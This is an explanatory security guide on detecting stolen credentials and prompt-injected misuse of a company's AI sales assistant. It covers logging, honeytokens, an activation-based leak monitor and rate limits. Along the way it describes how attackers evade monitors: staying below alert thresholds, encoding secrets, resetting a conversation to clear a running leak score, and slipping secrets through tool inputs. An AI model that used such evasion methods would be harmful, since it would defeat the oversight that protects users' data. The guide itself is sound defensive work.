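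Users can also be asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. These rejections indicate that users were reading the plans, though many of the rejected plans may have been unhelpful rather than unsafe.

Least privilege also reduces the number of approval requests. Larkfield's salespeople would have fewer to click through if the assistant couldn't send mail. If Larkfield decides that the assistant must send mail, it could require approval only for messages to new addresses or with attachments, and show the recipient and full text in each request. A salesperson might then see two requests a week instead of forty a day, and would be much more likely to read them.

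## Monitoring tool use and detecting stolen credentials

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but Larkfield still has to detect the theft. To do that, it needs a record of how its tools and credentials are used.

### What to record

To reconstruct a tool call, an investigator needs to know which user asked for it, which agent made it, which tool and credential the agent used, what inputs it sent and what the tool returned. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, adds details such as who approved the action and why the system refused a call. Refused calls are worth logging because a thief testing a stolen credential often causes a few.

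The log should identify the key without containing it, so that nobody can steal the key from the log. Customer data is harder to handle, because an investigator needs the account notes to see the malicious sentence that a customer planted there, but logging them gives Larkfield a second copy of private records to protect. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks in a store that few people can open.

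A record of a tool call may not show why the agent made it. Lejeail and Mooney, who work for the monitoring company Datadog, found that application logs could show an agent's final request without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. So their team had to start recording whole sessions.

No outside party sees everything. When the assistant looks up Northgate Clinic's contract, the details are spread out like this:

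| Detail | Larkfield's application | Model provider | Database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which salesperson asked | Yes | Only if the application passes it on | No |
| The question and the documents behind the call | Yes | Yes | No |
| The tool and its inputs | Yes | Yes | Only the resulting query |
| Which database key was used | Yes | No | Yes |
| The result | Yes | Yes, when it returns to the model | Yes |
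| A thief using a copy of the key elsewhere | No | No | Yes |

Like the database, other connected services often see only the holder of the credential, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

Larkfield can run a simple test based on the last row of the table. If the assistant's log has 200 queries for Tuesday and the database's log has 5,200 under the same key, somebody else made the other 5,000. This only works if no other program uses that key, which is a good reason to give each program its own.

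*Authorization Architectures* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The review suggests that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That is probably an overestimate, since some of the other 72% may be able to trace actions in most of their environments.

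*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that developers of agents should build the logging, companies that deploy them should protect the logs and set up alerts, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent. The logs need protection because an attacker who controls the agent may try to erase the evidence. One method gives each record a short code calculated from the record before it, so that if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the code in the next one. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the codes, so Larkfield should send a copy of the log to a system that the agent can't change.

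In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that checking each tool call and writing a tamper-evident record before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason not to do it.

### Signs of a stolen credential

Attackers give themselves away in several ways, though often to somebody other than the victim.

A thief who tests one stolen key with ten model providers sends each of them a single odd request, which none is likely to notice. Testing hundreds of keys with one provider is much easier to spot, because one address is presenting many customers' credentials. Capstone Technologies Group's *UNC7017 Uses Compromised ConnectWise Credential* reports that in the October misuse of ConnectWise's application, the sign-ins to 173 tenants came from one address. Each customer could see a familiar backup application signing in from an unfamiliar place, but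 only someone who can compare many customers, such as Microsoft or the security company Huntress, can see the wider pattern. According to Fernando, Huntress confirmed the 173 cases.

An integration usually connects from the same few network addresses for months, while salespeople log in from wherever they travel. A new address is therefore a stronger sign of theft for an integration's database key than for a salesperson's password. It can still be a false alarm if a supplier moves its servers, and a careful thief can avoid triggering it by working from a machine the victim already trusts.

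Monitoring software can record an agent's normal activity and flag departures from it, such as reading 3,000 records in an hour or calling a tool the agent has never used. An attacker with stolen credentials can avoid detection by working slowly enough to stay below the alert threshold.

**Sudden spending.** This is a good sign of LLMjacking and a poor sign of anything else.

Some attacks can be detected only by looking at a sequence of actions. Larkfield's assistant normally reads old emails and sends new ones, but it is not normal for it to read a message containing a password and then write to a stranger. *ChainWatch* (2026) applies this idea to MCP, drawing on research on ordinary networks, where a survey had counted 181 methods for detecting multi-step attacks. It criticises three existing MCP defences because their published tests covered only single calls or single servers.

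### Signs in the ARTEX campaign

In the campaign described in Microsoft's November report, attackers used ARTEX to find and abuse exposed application secrets. Jones reports that, besides the sign-ins from a single address, the researchers saw attempts to steal login tokens from Microsoft's application hosting service. They also saw system commands in the user agent, the field of a web request that identifies the program sending it.

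Some of these signs are much more reliable than others. A legitimate program has no reason to put system commands in its name, so Larkfield could treat every such name as an attack. A sign-in with a valid application secret looks normal unless somebody compares its address with those the application usually uses. The address let researchers link the campaign to one that the security company Todyl had described the day before, but it may not help for long because attackers can easily change addresses.

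Larkfield would also have to look in the right logs. Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026), a guide to finding traces of the related ConnectWise attack, explains that the activity took place almost entirely in cloud accounts and applications. Security software on employees' laptops would have seen little or nothing. The guide recommends these records instead:

- sign-in logs for applications as well as for people
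- audit logs of changes to administrator roles and application credentials
- activity logs for Microsoft's programming interface, and records of who opened which mail and files
- an inventory of connected applications and their permissions

Changes to roles and credentials are probably the best thing for a small company to monitor first. In some of the ConnectWise cases, the attackers gave themselves top administrator rights and added secrets to other applications so they could return. Larkfield might add a secret to an application five times a year, so an engineer can check each one by asking a colleague, which wouldn't be possible for every database query.

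### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. The detector will catch 99 attacks and flag about 1,000 legitimate calls, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,100 alerts will be real.

In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate calls that it flags, then

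share of alerts that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, the result depends mostly on *f*:

| Attacks caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

A detector is still useful when only 9% of its alerts are real, because a flagged call is about 900 times as likely to be malicious as a call picked at random. But if each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 92 hours of work a day. The company also can't let the detector revoke credentials by itself, because false alerts would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times a day.

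At Larkfield, with 2,000 calls a day, the same detector would raise about two false alarms daily, which one person can handle. But months or years might pass before a real attack, and by then that person may have stopped reading the alerts.

Raising an alarm only when two detectors both flag the same call can greatly reduce false alarms. If two detectors of this quality made independent mistakes, they would both flag about one legitimate call a day and 98 of the 100 attacks. But their mistakes usually aren't independent. For example, a salesperson who exports a client list from a hotel abroad triggers both the new-location detector and the volume detector.

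Published scores can hide the problem. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) tested ways to detect malicious agent tools. One detector, Safe-NID, scored 0.974 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. It got this score by flagging everything, which is only possible if about 95% of the test cases were malicious. On the million calls above, it would raise a million alerts. The paper also reports a measure that corrects for this imbalance, and on that measure Safe-NID did no better than chance. Scanners that read tools' descriptions and code missed nearly all the malicious tools.

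### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential planted so that any use of it reveals an intruder. Larkfield could create a database login that grants no access and leave its key in an old email. No salesperson needs the key, so an attempt to use it almost certainly comes from someone who has been searching the mailbox. The warning may also come early, since thieves tend to test keys before they steal much. Larkfield could also plant different keys in the repository and the server's settings to tell which place the intruder had reached.

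The idea of using decoys to detect intruders predates language model agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it to the security researcher Lance Spitzner, who described fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest later proposed honeywords, which are fake passwords stored among the real ones. A thief who cracks a stolen password file may try to log in with a fake password, which sets off an alarm.

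Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether honeytokens also work on AI attackers. In an early trial, a small model ignored every decoy. A real service key was also exposed on a debugging page, and the model took that and exported the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, in three versions of the system:

| What the debugging page returned | Sessions in which the model stole the records | Sessions in which the system cut the attacker off |
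| --- | --- | --- |
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A honeytoken | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented all the thefts, and the honeytoken added no measurable protection beyond that, but it did let the system identify the attacker. At Larkfield, this could expose an intruder who would otherwise keep looking for another way in. A honeytoken needs to be somewhere an attacker will look, because an attacker who already has a working key has no reason to explore.

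The study also found a kind of false alarm that was rare in older systems. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the honeytoken and used that instead, so it lost its access. This happened only once, in a small experiment with a weak model, but it suggests that Larkfield should keep honeytokens out of places where its own assistant routinely looks for settings. Ghifiardi's system blocked clients for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from such a mistake.

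### Planted credentials and the model's internal activity

An attacker may ask an agent to disguise a secret before revealing it, for example by encoding it or giving one character at a time. A filter that looks for the honeytoken in the agent's answer could then miss it. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype that combines three monitors:

1. **Activations.** These are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The monitor compares them with activations from ordinary requests and can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. It reads them at the end of the prompt, because the numbers at the key's own position can't reflect a request that comes later.
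2. **Planted credentials.** The prototype puts realistic fake keys in the text that the model sees and searches its answers for them. The software that runs the tools gets the real keys separately.
3. **A running total.** A third monitor estimates how much each answer reveals about the secrets and blocks the conversation when the total gets too high.

They tested the prototype on attacks from public collections and measured false alarms on 1,000 ordinary prompts. These are some of the results:

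| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for planted credentials alone | 30% | 0% |
| Ordinary output filter | 55% | 8% |
| Prototype without activations | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activations alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

The full prototype raises more false alarms than its other versions because it raises an alarm whenever any of its parts does. At its rates, a million calls with 100 attacks would produce about 18,000 false alerts and 94 real ones, so only 0.5% of the alerts would be real. The planted credentials produced no false alarms in 1,000 prompts. This doesn't prove that their true rate is zero, but it is probably very low, since an ordinary answer is very unlikely to contain a particular random string.

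Chauhan and Revankar also wrote 50 artificial conversations in which an attacker extracted secrets slowly. The running total detected 90% of them, compared with 6% for planted credentials alone. It missed conversations that ended early, and an attacker could reset the total by starting a new conversation.

The number of fake keys matters too. If a model can see *m* real keys and *k* fake ones, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of detection is

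*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the search misses a leaked fake. With one real key, three fakes and a 1% miss rate, the chance is about 74%. If Larkfield keeps its real keys in a broker, *m* is zero and every key that the model can see is a trap. The formula fails if something in the text shows which key is real, such as a note saying that it opens the database.

For tool integrations, the prototype's most serious gap is that it does not cover secrets sent as inputs to tools. If a malicious sentence tells Larkfield's assistant to email a password to a stranger, the password goes into the mail tool's input, while the answer on the salesperson's screen may just read "Done". Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend checking the inputs before the software sends them. An ordinary program could search the inputs for planted keys, though it might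 miss an encoded key.

Larkfield also couldn't use the activation monitor, because it rents its model and can't access the activations. The provider could run one, but the researchers tested only small open-weight models and didn't check whether a monitor built for one model works on another. The results are promising, but they give little evidence of how well the method would protect a commercial assistant.

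### Theft and detection times

The cases in earlier sections and Ghifiardi's experiment allow a rough comparison:

| Time | Who | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 seconds | Defender | A test system blocked a client after it logged in to a decoy |
| 10 seconds | Attacker | A thief tried a stolen cloud key |
| 5 minutes | Attacker | An ARTEX agent went from starting its search to taking data from a vault |
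| 69 minutes | Defender | Researchers discovered the malware in LiteLLM |
| Under 6 hours | Attacker | One attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials |
| 12 days | Defender | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens after the first known misuse |

The only defender faster than the attackers was a program tested in a laboratory. Its time comes from a single run, though an earlier version took about as long. In that run, the attacker held a valid token. The system refused the token after the alert, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In a separate experiment, agents took 39 to 59 seconds to use a honeytoken after finding it, and the system blocked each one on first use.

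A person can't respond in time to a theft that takes five minutes, so some responses have to be automatic. These should be easy to reverse and depend on signs that are almost never false, such as the use of a honeytoken or system commands in a program's name. The system could suspend a credential for 15 minutes and call an engineer, who decides whether to revoke it. For unusual volumes and new addresses, it is better to have a person review the activity or to require an extra login check.

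### Rate and spending limits

A limit on lookups slows a thief even when nobody has noticed the theft. Suppose Larkfield's database lists 4,000 clinics and its salespeople never look up more than 60 in an hour. If the database refuses more than 100 lookups an hour with the assistant's key, a thief gets about 8 records in five minutes and 600 in six hours. Copying all 4,000 would take 40 hours instead of a few minutes. That gives Larkfield more time to react, though it would not have been enough for a company that needed 12 days.

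The database, or a broker that holds the only copy of the key, has to enforce the limit, as with a permission. Setting it in the assistant's own settings is not enough.

A daily spending limit also caps the loss from a stolen credential and helps reveal the theft. If Larkfield normally pays $40 a day for its model and the provider cuts off service at $150, a thief can cost it at most $4,500 in a 30-day month. Some victims of LLMjacking lost more than $100,000 in a day. The assistant would also stop working each time the thief used up the allowance, so the salespeople would complain long before the invoice arrived. A budget that only sends a warning email doesn't cap the loss or interrupt the assistant.

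One request to an agent can set off many model calls and purchases, so counting requests is not enough. In July 2026, MITRE added a mitigation to ATLAS that recommends limiting an agent's retries, tool calls, parallel tasks and spending across the whole job. These limits also stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop when no attacker is involved, which may be the more common reason to need them.

Limits occasionally block legitimate work. Larkfield's quarterly report, for example, might need all 4,000 records at once. An engineer could raise the limit for an hour, or give the report its own key that works only on the night it runs. Raising the limit permanently would be easier, but a thief could then use the higher limit on any day.
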